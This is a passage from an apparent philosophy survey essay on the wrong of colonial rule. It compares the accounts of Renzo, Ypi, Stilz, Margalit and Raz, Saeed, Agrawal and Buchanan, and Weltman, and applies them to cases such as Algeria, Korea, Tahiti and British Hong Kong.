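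Real empires are harder to classify. Renzo's standard example of a colonized people is the Algerians, but France declared Algeria part of its territory in 1848. Japan formally annexed Korea in 1910 but governed it separately through a governor-general. Renzo can set aside legal status and ask whether the conquered people remained a separate political community, as Algerian Muslims arguably did when they voted in a separate electorate.

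Direct rule is a harder case for Renzo's account. He says that a directly ruled people remains an agent because it obeys the law, pays taxes and cooperates with officials, willingly or not. But an annexed people does all this too. If reluctant obedience is enough for agency, Crimeans have not lost theirs. If it is not, a people whose colonizer has replaced all its institutions has also lost its agency. His contrast between colonization and annexation works much better for a place like northern Nigeria, where the emirs' governments survived under British control.

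It also puts Renzo at odds with Snyder, who treats denying that another people is real as a mark of colonialism. On Renzo's account, such denial fits annexation better, because a state that absorbs a people stops treating it as separate. Lugard never told the people of Sokoto that they were really British, whereas in November 2026, with the war still going on, Vladimir Putin urged Ukrainians to "come over to our side because it's our common side", according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Tells Ukrainians to ‘Come Over to Our Side’ Despite War* (2026).

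Sviezhentsev's argument is a bigger challenge because it is about a different people, the Crimean Tatars. He describes how the Russian Empire and the Soviet Union displaced Crimea's indigenous population and brought in loyal settlers, and he argues that the resulting structures outlived the Soviet Union. The Tatars had their own representative assembly, the Mejlis, which Russia banned in 2016. By annexing the peninsula from Ukraine, a state could also impose or renew colonial rule over the Tatars. Renzo's theory allows for this, but he obscures it in his example by treating Crimeans as a single group.

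### Tyrants and individual members

Renzo argues that colonial rule wronged even peoples who already lived under tyrants or narrow elites, as many did. He compares the colonizer to a hypnotist who takes over a victim from a weaker hypnotist. The victim was not in control before, but the second hypnotist still wrongs him, because the victim has an interest in making his own decisions and could do so if both hypnotists left him alone.

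Renzo thinks the colonizer does something that the tyrant was not already doing. A tyrant and his circle have far too much influence over their own people's decisions, but the decisions still belong to that people. A colonizer takes them over from outside. Renzo connects colonial rule to the right of peoples to determine their political status without external interference, and tyranny to the right of individuals to take part in their country's government. He accepts that the victims may not care which right their rulers have violated.

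The principles do differ, since a people can win independence and still have no vote. But it is odd to say that a tyrant's decrees belong to the people. A peasant whom nobody consulted is no more the author of his own king's tax than of a colonial governor's. Renzo makes an exception only for regimes so brutal that their subjects can no longer act as a group.

Valentini asks whether colonialism wrongs the group or its individual members, and Renzo answers that it wrongs both. A colonizer wrongs a people by violating its members' shared interest in deciding together. The members share this interest, as the couple does in his family example, even though they disagree about what the people should do. Renzo's account therefore satisfies normative individualism without requiring everyone to like the laws.

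Renzo's account also deals with Valentini's anarchists. He holds that French citizens who are not committed to making decisions with their fellow citizens are not really members of the French political community, though they may still have to obey its laws. If another country colonized France, they would not suffer the distinctive wrong of colonialism, though they would suffer any killing or enslavement that came with it. As with Stilz's Einstein, people who do not care about governing themselves together have less to complain about. Some colonial subjects may have been strongly committed to their village but not at all to the larger territory. For them, the wrong would lie in what the colonizer did to the village.

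Renzo adds that outsiders must respect a group's decisions only if the group is reasonably just. That condition seems to weaken his reply about tyrants, since a tyranny is not reasonably just. The most natural way to reconcile the two is to say that outsiders need not respect the tyrant's decisions but must leave his subjects free to make their own.

### Making Frenchmen

A colonial power can also let its subjects vote while trying to control how they think. In the late nineteenth century, France offered full citizenship to Africans in its colonies if they became Christians and adopted a French way of life. Officials pressed chiefs to send their sons to France for training. Arthur Girault, whose manual trained colonial administrators, explained that natives who could learn French ideas should receive education, the vote and European clothes. Those who resisted French civilization were "exterminated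 or pushed" aside.

Renzo quotes the historian Oludare Idowu's description of the ideal product of this policy in Senegal, the *assimilé*, who was to be "in everything except in the color of his skin, a Frenchman". Such a person might have a say in government, but Renzo thinks it did not express his own agency, because France had manipulated the values behind it. He considers this manipulation worse than a threat, which leaves a person's values unchanged.

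Renzo's most extreme evidence comes from Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique who joined the Algerian independence movement. Fanon described a detention centre at Berrouaghia where prisoners had to shout for hours that they did not belong to the National Liberation Front, the main nationalist organization. They then had to admit that they had once belonged to it and had been wrong, and finally to declare that Algeria's future was French and that they were French too. In return they got food or a pause in the torture. Renzo concludes that violence is central to the colonial wrong when colonizers use it to take over people's wills. He rejects Bufacchi's broader claim about arbitrary violence, because domestic tyrants are arbitrarily violent too, and because a colonizer could break people's wills by following published rules.

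A vote extracted at Berrouaghia did not express the voter's own will. Schools are a more difficult case, since every state teaches children values they did not choose, and France was doing the same to peasants in Brittany. In 1914 voters in Senegal's four oldest colonial towns elected Blaise Diagne, an African with a French education, to the parliament in Paris, where he secured a law confirming their citizenship. It would be insulting to say that Diagne's decisions were really France's. Renzo has a stronger case if he objects to what France demanded in return for the vote. France would listen to Africans only after they had given up the customs by which they might have governed themselves, and even someone who went on to think independently in French could complain of that.

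### Empire without legal authority

By the late nineteenth century Britain ruled India, which historians call formal empire, and had great economic power over independent Argentina, which they call informal empire. Vrousalis (2016), in *Imperialism, Globalization and Resistance*, counts both as imperialism, which he defines as the domination of one state or political community by another. He argues that informal empire also affects a country's politics, because whoever controls much of its economy gains some control over its government. He thinks the two forms differ mainly in method. Colonial imperialism relies on force and threats, while informal imperialism can work through bribery, deception and manipulation.

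Renzo can agree that informal empire wrongs its victims and still deny that it wrongs them in the colonial way. But his test can give strange results. Suppose a foreign ambassador secretly chooses one country's cabinet for thirty years, while another country has a foreign governor who can lawfully veto its bills and does so twice. On Renzo's account, only the second country could be a colony, although the first has had far less control over its own affairs. This is consistent with his account, since he does not claim that the distinctive wrong is always the most serious one, but it suggests that most of what people lose under colonial rule comes from foreign control itself, and that legal authority adds a further injury.

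Agrawal and Buchanan object that accounts like Renzo's make neocolonialism and internal colonialism unintelligible. Neocolonialism usually means the continued control of a formally independent country, and internal colonialism the colonial treatment of a group within a state's own borders. The objection is too strong, because Renzo can say that neocolonial control resembles colonial rule in meeting his first condition and lacks only the second. An indigenous people that still acts as a community, but whose decisions the surrounding state may lawfully overrule, seems to meet both. Renzo could also adopt Weltman's point that a per se wrong need not be unique to colonialism. But he would then give up his claim to have found something distinctive, and he rejected forced association because it was not distinctive.

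The demand for legal authority has another difficulty. Some philosophers of law would say that if colonial rule is wrong, Britain never had real authority over its colonies, and so the colonies never lost their right to govern themselves. For readers who agree, Renzo offers a revised second condition, that the colonizer treats a people as if it had no right against outside control. He believes this condition still excludes blackmail and rigged elections.

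It does exclude a foreign power that hides what it is doing, since people seldom hide what they think they are entitled to do. But some powers interfere openly. After invading Czechoslovakia in 1968, the Soviet government claimed that socialist states had a right to intervene wherever socialism was in danger. Czechoslovakia kept its seat at the United Nations and went on signing treaties, so it was not a colony by Renzo's original test, though it may have been one by the revised test. If so, Kotelawala would have had a good case when he asked at Bandung whether Hungary and Poland were colonies, and Nehru could not have answered him just by pointing out that they were recognized sovereign states.

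## Disrespect for the colonized and their cultures, 1990 to 2026

Colonizers often had contempt for the people they ruled, and several philosophers think this contempt explains much of what was wrong with colonial rule. According to Archer and Matheson's *Emotional Imperialism*, the viceroy of India in 1900 justified keeping Indians out of the colonial administration by calling them "less than schoolchildren". Renzo's and the republicans' accounts don't depend on colonizers' attitudes, because Renzo asks who controls a people's decisions and republicans ask who has power over whom.

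A colonizer can deny a cultural group its own government, force a foreign culture on it, or treat its members as intellectually inferior. Colonizers often did all three, but each objection needs its own argument, because a governor could leave a group's temples and languages alone and still think its members unfit to govern.

### Cultures and self-government

In *National Self-Determination* (1990), Margalit and Raz base the claim to self-government on what they call encompassing groups. The culture of such a group shapes much of its members' lives, including their holidays, careers and marriages. Most members are strangers, but they recognize each other as members, and belonging affects how they see themselves. Nobody has to earn membership; as Margalit and Raz put it, being a good Irishman is an achievement, but being an Irishman is not.

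They think these groups matter because of what they do for their members. If a culture decays or suffers persecution, its members have fewer worthwhile things to do with their lives. People's self-respect also depends partly on how others regard their group. An Irishwoman in a country where everyone mocks the Irish has something to complain about even if nobody has insulted her personally.

Margalit and Raz value self-government as a means, because sometimes a group cannot prosper or keep its self-respect without it. They reject the stronger argument that people need a state of their own to express their membership in a group, because people can do that in the politics of a state they share with other groups.

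Margalit and Raz treat whether a group would be better off with its own state and who should decide this as separate questions. They give the right to decide to the group if it forms a large majority in the territory, and its choice is binding even if it is mistaken. They reason that groups without a state are often "persecuted, despised, or neglected", and that a group's own members are best placed to judge this danger. An empire that honoured Irish culture and governed the Irish well would still violate this right if it refused them the choice.

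The right holds only if an overwhelming majority wants independence, the new state is likely to respect its inhabitants' basic rights, and it avoids gravely harming other countries. A colonial power cannot count the loss of its unjust profits as a harm. The group must also be trying to protect its prosperity and self-respect. Katanga, a province of the Congo, could not claim independence just to keep its uranium mines to itself.

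Stilz rejects the nationalist idea, for which she cites Margalit and Raz, that political boundaries should follow cultural ones. She argues that a government that privileges one culture treats citizens of other nationalities as if they had less of a stake in its institutions. She thinks it should instead recognize all the cultures on its territory, for example through bilingual schools. Margalit and Raz can accept much of this, since they see nothing wrong with multinational states. But they let a cultural majority draw a border partly to protect its own culture, and minorities inside that border may reasonably doubt that the state is equally theirs.

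A bigger problem is that few colonies contained just one encompassing group. The Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo each dominated a region of Nigeria, but none was a majority of the whole colony. Taken literally, the theory implies that groups like these had the right to self-determination and Nigerians as a whole did not. Margalit and Raz could reply that people often belong to several groups, and that opposing the British had made Nigerians into one. But people can oppose the same ruler without sharing a culture. Nigeria fits more easily with Gadomski's view that people can claim self-determination because they were subordinated together.

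### Imposing a culture

Butt identifies domination, exploitation and cultural imposition as features that regularly appear in descriptions of colonialism. He notes that colonizers imposed their culture for different reasons. Some thought their race or customs superior, some wanted to spread their religion, and others found a common culture useful for keeping control. An official could make French the language of the courts to simplify his work without despising Arabic. Butt also says that colonialism "frequently" involved cultural imposition, which allows for colonies without it.

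Archer and Matheson extend the idea to people's feelings. They borrow William Reddy's term "emotional regime" for a society's norms about which emotions are appropriate and how to control and express them. Their best example is Tahiti. William Bligh, a British naval officer who sailed there in 1787, visited a woman mourning her dead child. She burst out laughing when she saw him, and he concluded that she felt no sorrow. The anthropologist Robert Levy later argued that the islanders used dramatic displays of grief to keep strong feelings under control. European visitors saw the displays as childlike, and one founder of the London mission cited "the temper of the people" as a reason to begin its work in Tahiti.

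The missionaries ended many of the islanders' games and entertainments. In 1891 the American writer Henry Adams found the Tahitians "hopelessly bored". Levy reports that some of their words for joy had disappeared and others had weakened.

Archer and Matheson argue that imposing emotional norms wrongs people even if the new norms are better. Even if the missionaries had replaced a cruel mourning custom with a gentle one, the Tahitians would have had a complaint, because two groups with different customs should decide together, as equals, how to accommodate each other. This standard, which comes from Ypi, explains why the imposition was wrong, but it would apply equally to an imposed tax or fishing rule. The cultural content of what was imposed helps explain how much the Tahitians lost.

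These examples also show that cultural imposition can happen without colonial rule. The missionaries had changed Tahitian life well before France established its protectorate in 1842. Archer and Matheson describe how Franciscans in the Chinese province of Shanxi banned Catholics from kowtowing before a coffin, which earlier Jesuit missionaries had allowed. China's defeat in the Opium Wars helped bring the Franciscans there, but Shanxi was not a colony. In northern Nigeria, by contrast, Lugard promised not to interfere with Islam, and the British kept most Christian missions out of the emirates. Cultural imposition was a serious wrong in many colonies, but it does not make colonial rule wrong in itself.

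### Who counts as a knower

Saeed (2024), in *So, what's wrong with colonialism?*, argues that colonizers wronged people above all by refusing to recognize them as knowers. He starts from the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of epistemic injustice, which has two forms. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads listeners to believe someone less than they should, as when a jury doubts a witness because of her accent. In hermeneutical injustice, prejudice keeps a group from contributing to the concepts a society uses to understand people's experiences.

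Saeed thinks colonialism went further than either, because colonizers not only neglected what the colonized knew but built institutions on the premise that this knowledge did not exist. His clearest example is *terra nullius*, the legal doctrine that a territory belonged to no one. To call inhabited land unowned, colonizers had to deny that its inhabitants' customs were laws. An Aboriginal elder might have explained exactly who could hunt where, but under this doctrine nothing he said could establish title to the land. Australian courts rejected the doctrine only in 1992, in the *Mabo* case.

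On Saeed's account, this injustice was the foundation of colonialism, although greed for land, labour and markets was also a cause. Without the injustice, he says, the massacres and seizures of territory would not have happened, "at least not so readily". That qualification is important because Catholic troops killed perhaps 20,000 people in the German city of Magdeburg in 1631, although nobody had denied that Germans could reason. Contempt probably made colonial massacres easier, but it was not necessary for them.

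Some of Saeed's historical evidence is weaker than he suggests. He quotes Vitoria as saying that native Americans were close to madness and unfit to run a commonwealth. But Vitoria discussed this claim only for the sake of argument, and he based his own case for Spanish rule on the right to trade. Someone could therefore defend conquest without the idea that Saeed considers essential.

Saeed also uses Algeria to criticize Renzo's contrast between colonies and annexed territories. He says Russia annexed Crimea to include its population, whereas France took over Algeria and excluded the Algerians. This is a good objection to relying on legal status. But he follows the writer Albert Memmi in claiming that the colonized never had a legal route to equal membership, which is too strong for Algeria. From 1865 Muslims could apply for French citizenship if they gave up their status under Muslim personal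 law. Very few did. The condition supports Saeed, though, because it disqualified Muslims for living under Muslim law on marriage and inheritance.

British India is a harder case for Saeed. From 1772, the East India Company's courts in Bengal consulted Hindu and Muslim scholars on questions such as marriage and inheritance. The British accepted these men as experts while continuing to rule them. Saeed could reply that British judges still chose which questions to ask and which texts to trust. That is a fair criticism of the courts, but it mainly concerns who had the final say.

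### The non-autonomy assumption

Agrawal and Buchanan also trace the other wrongs of colonialism to a low opinion of the colonized, but they define it more narrowly, as the belief that the colonized were as incapable of managing their own affairs as children or mentally incompetent adults. They call this the non-autonomy assumption. The League of Nations' mandates, which put whole peoples under tutelage, rested on an official version of it.

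Agrawal and Buchanan consider severe economic injustice and humiliation the most serious of the other wrongs, and argue that the assumption facilitated or grounded both. The comparison with children suggests how, since a guardian may decide where a child lives and what happens to her property without asking her. An official who saw an African farmer as a child could take charge of his land, make him build roads for the good of his character and flog him for disobedience without thinking that he had mistreated an equal. He could also call a grey-haired man "boy" without seeing it as an insult.

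But a guardian is supposed to act for the child's benefit. An uncle who spends his niece's inheritance on himself is a thief, however young she is. Mill thought that "barbarians" needed foreign government, yet he condemned conquest for plunder. So even if the assumption excused control, it would not by itself excuse exploitation. It probably helped exploiters indirectly, because people rarely take a ward's complaints about her guardian seriously if they think she cannot judge her own interests. Saeed's account helps Agrawal and Buchanan's here, because a colonizer who dismisses what his subjects tell him can rob them for a long time without having to admit it.

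Calling a belief a wrong may also seem odd. Butt separates whether colonists were bad people from whether they treated others unjustly. An official brought up on false racial science may deserve little blame for believing it, but he still wrongs the people he governs when he acts on it. *On Relational Injustice* avoids this problem by defining its central wrong as an unjustified lower status that combines prejudice against a group with formal institutions, such as a civil service. Agrawal and Buchanan's account is more convincing if it likewise treats the assumption as something colonizers put into practice.

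Agrawal and Buchanan think that Ypi, Stilz and Renzo miss much of this disrespect by concentrating on political structures. They accept that taking away a people's self-determination was a serious wrong, and that the non-autonomy assumption encouraged it. But they consider it a more basic wrong to deny that people can run their own lives than to deny them a share in running a state. Independence would not, for example, redress the wrong done to a man whose employer had called him "boy" for thirty years. In a passage that Weltman quotes, they add that political accounts do not convey the full extent of colonial humiliation or the lasting damage to how the colonized saw themselves.

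They are right that the political accounts say little about such a man, but the colonizers' assumption may not always have been about individuals. The League of Nations' Covenant expressed doubt that certain peoples could cope with "the strenuous conditions of the modern world". Someone could share that doubt and still think that the members of those peoples ran their farms and families well. His assumption would be about political competence, and it would be hard to call it more basic than the denial of self-government it served to justify.

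Agrawal and Buchanan also apply their account to neocolonialism and internal colonialism. They argue that the most serious wrongs did not end with independence, because the inequalities of power behind them persist and stronger parties still fail to treat weaker ones as equals. A foreign adviser who assumes that a finance minister cannot understand her own country's budget has much the same attitude as a colonial official, although he does not govern anyone.

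The account works well for some cases of internal colonialism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that indigenous peoples still live in settler-colonial states. In 1831 Chief Justice John Marshall compared Indian nations' relation to the United States to that of a ward to a guardian. The Cherokee, whose case he was deciding, had a written constitution and their own newspaper. Seven years later the United States forced them to march a thousand miles west, and Saeed recounts that thousands died.

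But attitudes alone do not make a relationship colonial. In Marshall's time, husbands controlled their wives' property on similar grounds. Agrawal and Buchanan need to add that one people takes this attitude towards another and has power over it. Many people would also call it neocolonialism if a mining company corrupted a government whose ministers it considered very shrewd. Agrawal and Buchanan say that the fundamental wrong was "grounded in inequalities of power". A republican such as Pettit would reply that holding such power over a people was already a wrong, and perhaps a more fundamental one.

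### Virginia, Algeria and Korea

Weltman's first criticism is that Agrawal and Buchanan answer a different question from their opponents. They had defended their reading as charitable. Many non-colonial regimes also fail to meet the standards that Ypi, Stilz and Renzo set, so Agrawal and Buchanan concluded that the three must have meant colonialism's fundamental wrong rather than one unique to it. Weltman replies that the three meant a per se wrong, which need not be unique. Leaving out humiliation is therefore no objection to Ypi's answer, since a benign colony might not involve it.

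Weltman is right about this, but it does not refute Agrawal and Buchanan's own theory. They could say theirs is the best account of the fundamental wrong because nobody else has offered one. Weltman therefore argues that the theory fails on its own terms. He finds their definition of "fundamental" unclear and takes the fundamental wrong to be the one that supposedly legitimated the others. He says that on any plausible reading, this wrong should appear in typical and terrible cases of colonialism. He describes three such cases in which he thinks the non-autonomy assumption was missing, at least at first.

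James I's charter for Virginia called the inhabitants "Infidels and Savages" but also let the colonists make coins for trading with them. Weltman infers from the coins that the English expected to deal with rational people. The inference is weak, since people also trade with those they don't consider fully rational, such as children. James also wanted to bring the inhabitants in time "to human Civility, and to a settled and quiet Government", which counts against Weltman because it suggests James thought they did not yet govern themselves properly. In Weltman's favour, the colonists staged a coronation for the Native American leader Powhatan in 1608, which would have been strange if they considered him incapable of ruling.

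France invaded Algeria in 1830 on the pretext of a diplomatic insult. The dey of Algiers, who governed under the Ottoman Empire, had struck the French consul in a dispute over debts. Weltman argues that the blow would have been less insulting if the French had thought Algerians childlike. But the dey belonged to a Turkish ruling elite, so French anger at him is weak evidence of how the French saw the Arabs and Berbers he governed. The example does show that France had other reasons to invade, including Charles X's wish to appear as a Christian defender of civilization. We can learn less from it about the 132 years of French rule that followed. Under the native code of 1881, for instance, administrators could punish Muslims without trial for acts that were not crimes when Europeans committed them.

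According to Weltman, Japan colonized Korea mainly to protect its own sovereignty by controlling the surrounding area and to gain standing in the world. He adds that Japanese settlers complained because the colonial government treated Koreans as potential citizens and not as uncivilized barbarians. But a government can treat people as potential citizens and still see them as less than equals, as it does children. Until 1920, the colonial authorities could punish Koreans, but not Japanese, by flogging. The settlers' complaint also shows that many Japanese in Korea held a cruder version of the assumption, even if their government did not.

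None of the three is a clean counterexample. Together they make it plausible that states often decided to conquer for money, security or prestige, but Agrawal and Buchanan can accept this if the assumption only made the later wrongs easier to commit. A better case for Weltman might be the Boers, the Dutch-speaking settlers whose two South African republics Britain annexed in 1900. More than 25,000 Boer civilians died in British camps during the war. Some British officers despised the Boers, but by 1907 Britain had restored their self-government, so it evidently thought them capable of it. It left the Black majority there without the vote. Agrawal and Buchanan's theory explains this difference very well, but not why the Boers had a complaint about British rule before 1907.

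### A respectful colonizer

Suppose a naval power takes over an island because it wants the harbour. Its officials learn the language, pay to maintain the temples and consult local scholars about the law. The officials believe the islanders could govern themselves, but do not let them. They do not impose their culture, discredit the islanders' knowledge or make the non-autonomy assumption. Agrawal and Buchanan could still object to any exploitation, but the wrong they call fundamental would be absent.

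Margalit and Raz can object that the islanders have a right to decide whether to have their own state. But they defend this right partly as a practical arrangement for a world without a reliable international court. If such a court found that the islanders' culture was flourishing and that everyone respected it, and decided to leave the navy in charge, Margalit and Raz would have little reason to object.

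Preserving a culture may be less respectful than it looks. Under indirect rule, British officials in Africa had to decide which customs were traditional and who counted as a chief. A young man in Kano who wanted to reform the emirate had to contend with both the emir and the British officials who kept the emir in office. On the island, officials could avoid this by letting people change any custom they liked, but the islanders would still not control the part of their culture that governed them.

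A defender of the respect accounts could say that refusing to let competent people govern themselves is disrespectful, whatever the officials feel. Moore thinks that foreign rule implies that its subjects are unfit to govern themselves, and Valentini suggests that a takeover can disrespect people by ignoring their shared norms for making decisions. But whether ignoring people's wishes is disrespectful depends on whose decision it is. Your neighbour doesn't disrespect you by painting his own house without asking you, but he does if he paints yours, even if he admires your taste and chooses a colour you like. The islanders have the same kind of complaint if the government of the island was theirs to decide, and showing that it was requires an argument for self-government of the kind that Ypi, Stilz and Renzo tried to provide.

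## Which accounts condemn foreign rule that brings real benefits

Philosophers in this debate tend to choose examples that suit their own accounts. In Valentini's example, Canadians have equal votes. In Stilz's, Libyans have a dictator to escape from, and in Renzo's, Tanganyikans keep their traditional leaders. Applying all the accounts to the same place makes them easier to compare.

Imagine a territory of five million people where life expectancy at birth is 50. A richer state takes it over without a fight and without asking anyone. Twenty years later life expectancy is 65, and everyone agrees that the new government caused the increase. That government protects basic rights, including free speech and association, but gives its subjects no vote.

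The accounts differ over which facts make colonial rule wrong, so the case needs a few more details. Before the takeover, the territory had a poor but reasonably just government of its own. The ruler has kept a local council, but the ruler's governor can veto its decisions. No settlers have come, and nobody has lost land. The courts and schools use the ruler's language. Most of the people would rather govern themselves, and they could do it decently.

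The table gives a verdict on this case and on five variations that each change one fact. "Wrong" means wrong in one respect, not wrong overall. Few of these philosophers discuss all six cases, so some verdicts are inferences from what they say about similar cases.

| Account | Original case | Equal votes | Ruler invited in | Tyranny before | Oppression likely afterwards | Local culture respected |
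|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ypi | Wrong | Wrong, but can fade | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Valentini | Wrong | Perhaps wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Weltman | Depends on results | Not wrong | Depends on results | Depends on results | Depends on results | Depends on results |
| Stilz | Wrong | Wrong | Not wrong if people can withdraw | Wrong | Legitimate for now | Wrong |
| Ferguson and Veneziani | Wrong | Wrong | Not wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
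| Pettit | Wrong | Wrong at first | Wrong unless people can dismiss the ruler | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Renzo | Wrong | Wrong, as annexation | Wrong if permanent | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Margalit and Raz | Wrong | Wrong | Not wrong | Wrong | Not wrong | Wrong |
| Agrawal and Buchanan | Depends on officials' beliefs | Depends on officials' beliefs | Depends on officials' beliefs | Depends on officials' beliefs | Depends on officials' beliefs | Depends on officials' beliefs |

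Two of the accounts do not settle the original case. For Agrawal and Buchanan, the fundamental wrong is a belief that the subjects cannot run their own lives, and we cannot tell from the example what the officials believe. Weltman thinks a benign colony would presumably lack this wrong. His own verdict depends on whether the results are just. Fifteen extra years of life count heavily in the ruler's favour, but many theories of justice object to denying people a vote, so he would have to ask whether an independent government would do better overall.

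Since the ruler took no land, Moore could object only to the political domination.

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the ruling country abolishes the council and the governorship, makes the territory a province, and gives everyone there an equal vote in the ruling country's parliament. If the ruling country has 45 million people at home, they outnumber the new voters by nine to one.

This removes Ypi's objection to how the ruler governs but not her objection to how its rule began. That objection can lapse only after the effects of that beginning have disappeared. Valentini objected to the original case because the people lacked equal status, which they now have. On one of her explanations, nothing is left to object to and any remaining unease is mistaken. On the other, the ruler still showed disrespect by ignoring the procedures of a reasonably just society. Pettit would object to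 the forced union, but not necessarily to what followed it.

Weltman describes colonialism as "annexation with an ocean in between" and has no objection in principle to a bloodless annexation that benefits people. Renzo treats annexation as a different wrong from colonialism. When the people gain their votes, they lose the council through which they could at least act as a group. On his view, oddly, the reform therefore ends the colonial wrong by ending the separate political community that suffered it. A resident who cares mainly about having some influence could reasonably think this an improvement, while one who cares about the community could think it worse.

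The other verdicts stay the same if the ruler gives people a vote in its parliament. Stilz, like Margalit and Raz, thinks people who want a parliament of their own may claim one, and a vote in the ruler's parliament does not satisfy that claim. The vote also does not return the right to make laws for the territory, which Ferguson and Veneziani think the ruler took from its owners.

More of the verdicts change if the people invited the foreign state to rule. Suppose 70 percent of voters in a free referendum had asked the foreign state to govern them without giving them a vote. Margalit and Raz would say that the group had used its right to decide, even if it decided badly. Ferguson and Veneziani would treat the referendum as a valid transfer of the right to make laws, if the people had held that right as a group. By Weltman's definition, this rule would not be colonialism, because the people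 consented, although its results could still be unjust.

Ypi and Valentini would still object if the people had invited the foreign rule, because they would be like a slave who freely chose a kind master. For Stilz and Pettit, it matters whether the people can end the arrangement. This probably matters for Renzo too, because he objects to colonial rule partly on the ground that a colonized people has no right against outside control, and a people that can cancel its invitation has kept that right.

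Even when a referendum approves foreign rule, it matters whether people can vote again. If 70 percent vote in favour, the ruler still lacks the consent of the 30 percent who voted against and of everyone born later. If no further vote is possible, a child born the following year grows up under a foreign government because her parents' neighbours voted for it.

A previous tyranny changes none of the verdicts in the table, although defenders of empire have often pointed to the tyrants that colonizers replaced. It does narrow Valentini's objection. On her view, the people could not complain about a takeover that made their society more just, but they could still complain that they have no vote, as they could under an undemocratic government of their own. The others think that bad government at home does not weaken a people's claim against outsiders. Weltman treats the tyrant mainly as evidence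 of what might replace the foreign ruler.

The verdicts change more if, once the ruler left, one part of the population would take over and persecute the rest. The right to independence that Margalit and Raz defend no longer applies, because it requires that the new state be likely to respect basic rights. Stilz allows the foreign ruler to stay for the time being. She adds in a note that a group that cannot build minimally just institutions even with outside help may not claim self-determination.

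Weltman thinks this concession leaves Stilz little better able than he is to condemn beneficial colonial rule. In her book, she says that such a ruler has only a temporary permission to enforce the law while it prepares the people to govern themselves. He replies that an opponent of colonial rule wants to hear that the colonial government should not exist, and that on Stilz's view every government is temporary, because it loses its legitimacy over any group that becomes alienated from it. The first part of his reply is fair, but the second overlooks the provisional ruler's duty to work towards its own replacement even while it governs well. Norway's government has no such duty and may carry on for as long as Norwegians support it.

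Ypi would say that foreign rule is no less wrong when danger makes it necessary. The danger does not change Renzo's verdict either, because he treats intervention to restore a people's self-determination as a separate subject. Pettit could add that if the ruler left, part of the population would only fall under a worse master. This gives the ruler a reason to stay, but it does not make the ruler's power any less arbitrary.

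Respecting local culture would not change any account's verdict on foreign rule. If the courts and schools switched to the local language but the governor could still veto the council's decisions, Margalit and Raz would have less reason to think the group needed its own state. They would still let the group decide whether to have one. Renzo's additional objection to rulers who manipulate their subjects' values would no longer apply.

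### Whether the benefits outweigh the wrong

Most of these philosophers can say firmly that something is wrong with the original case, but they give much less help to someone deciding whether the ruler should leave. Ypi says she is not interested in how wrong colonial rule is compared with other oppressive relationships. Discussing her story of the two forced marriages, she even allows that there may sometimes be an obligation to end the first and begin the second. Renzo says that a benign colonial power would be less bad than the real ones, but doesn't say by how much.

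Stilz says more than the others about how much weight a claim to self-determination carries. She thinks the claim is strongest when a group suffers violations of its human rights, has no political representation and is persistently alienated from its institutions. In the original case the people are unrepresented and alienated, and in the version with equal votes they are only alienated. She believes that alienation alone can justify imposing at least moderate burdens on other people, though not always very heavy ones. Her account ranks the two cases, but it gives no way to compare a people's wish to govern itself with fifteen years of life.

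If 150,000 babies are born in the territory each year, the rise in life expectancy gives each year's newborns about 2.25 million more expected years of life in total. If the only alternative to foreign rule were to lose all those years, it would be hard to tell a parent that the ruler must leave at once.

A benefit can justify the part of foreign rule that people object to only if it depends on that part. Vaccines and clean water may require foreign money and doctors, and perhaps for a time foreign administrators. It is much less obvious that they require a governor's veto. A foreign power might have been justified in taking over during an epidemic but have no good reason to stay after training local doctors. Or it might have a good reason to stay but none to refuse people a vote. Citing the total benefit of foreign rule does not show that any one of these decisions was justified.

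It also matters who weighs the benefits of foreign rule against self-government. Suppose the people could govern themselves with a life expectancy of 60, and most of them would accept shorter lives in exchange for self-government. An adult patient may refuse treatment that would prolong her life, and a doctor who treats her anyway wrongs her even if the treatment works. But when life expectancy is as low as 50, many of the deaths are usually those of young children, who cannot make that choice for themselves. Most countries do not let parents refuse a child's life-saving treatment merely because they would refuse it for themselves. The people's choice should therefore count for a great deal, but it should not settle the matter. The ruler's judgment should count for less, since the ruler has an interest in staying.

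Weltman recognizes no separate wrong in foreign rule to weigh against its benefits. If foreign rule is the most just arrangement available, on his view the ruler has nothing to make up for, whereas on Ypi's view the people being ruled still have a complaint. Weltman and Ypi could support the same policy now but disagree about whether the ruler should look for a way to end foreign rule.

### British Hong Kong

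Hong Kong, which had about five million people in 1981, resembled the original case in its last decades under Britain. Between 1971 and 1991, life expectancy rose from about 68 to 75 for men and from about 75 to 81 for women, though these figures do not show how much of the rise was due to British rule. Hong Kong's courts were largely independent and its newspapers criticized the government, but harsh laws on sedition and public assembly remained in force for much of the period.

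London appointed Hong Kong's governor, and until 1985 none of the Legislative Council's members were elected. Voters first chose members directly in 1991, when they filled 18 of the 60 seats. Even in 1995, the last election under British rule, they filled only 20, while occupational groups and an election committee chose the rest.

British Hong Kong shows that a foreign government can protect its subjects' most basic rights for decades while denying them control of it, so the benign colony philosophers imagine is more realistic than it sounds. Hong Kong is still far from a perfect example, since Britain acquired Hong Kong Island in the First Opium War, and until 1946 the law largely kept Chinese residents from living on the Peak, the most desirable district.

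Many of Hong Kong's people had fled there from mainland China, and in the early 1980s there was wide support for keeping the existing arrangements, but neither fact clearly shows that they accepted British rule. Moving there showed that a refugee preferred Hong Kong to the mainland, not that he was content to have no vote there. Stilz gives less weight to support that comes from fear or practical calculation, and people who dreaded rule from Beijing had both reasons to support the British.

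No one offered Hong Kong's people independence either. In 1972 the United Nations removed Hong Kong from its list of colonial territories at China's request. When Britain and China negotiated its future between 1982 and 1984, China refused to let Hong Kong's people take part as a separate party. The British government then published the draft agreement and opened an office to collect opinions on it, but it told residents that the text could not be changed and that the alternative was no agreement. The office reported that most people found the agreement acceptable. Under those conditions, we can learn almost nothing from their answer about whether they would have preferred to govern themselves.

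The 1997 handover is better evidence of what Hong Kong's residents lacked. Britain transferred more than six million people to China without a referendum. It had little bargaining power, because its lease on most of the territory was running out and China could have taken the rest by force. But even residents who had been governed well had no vote on the most important political decision of their lifetimes, and Pettit's account explains why they might have considered themselves unfree long before 1997.

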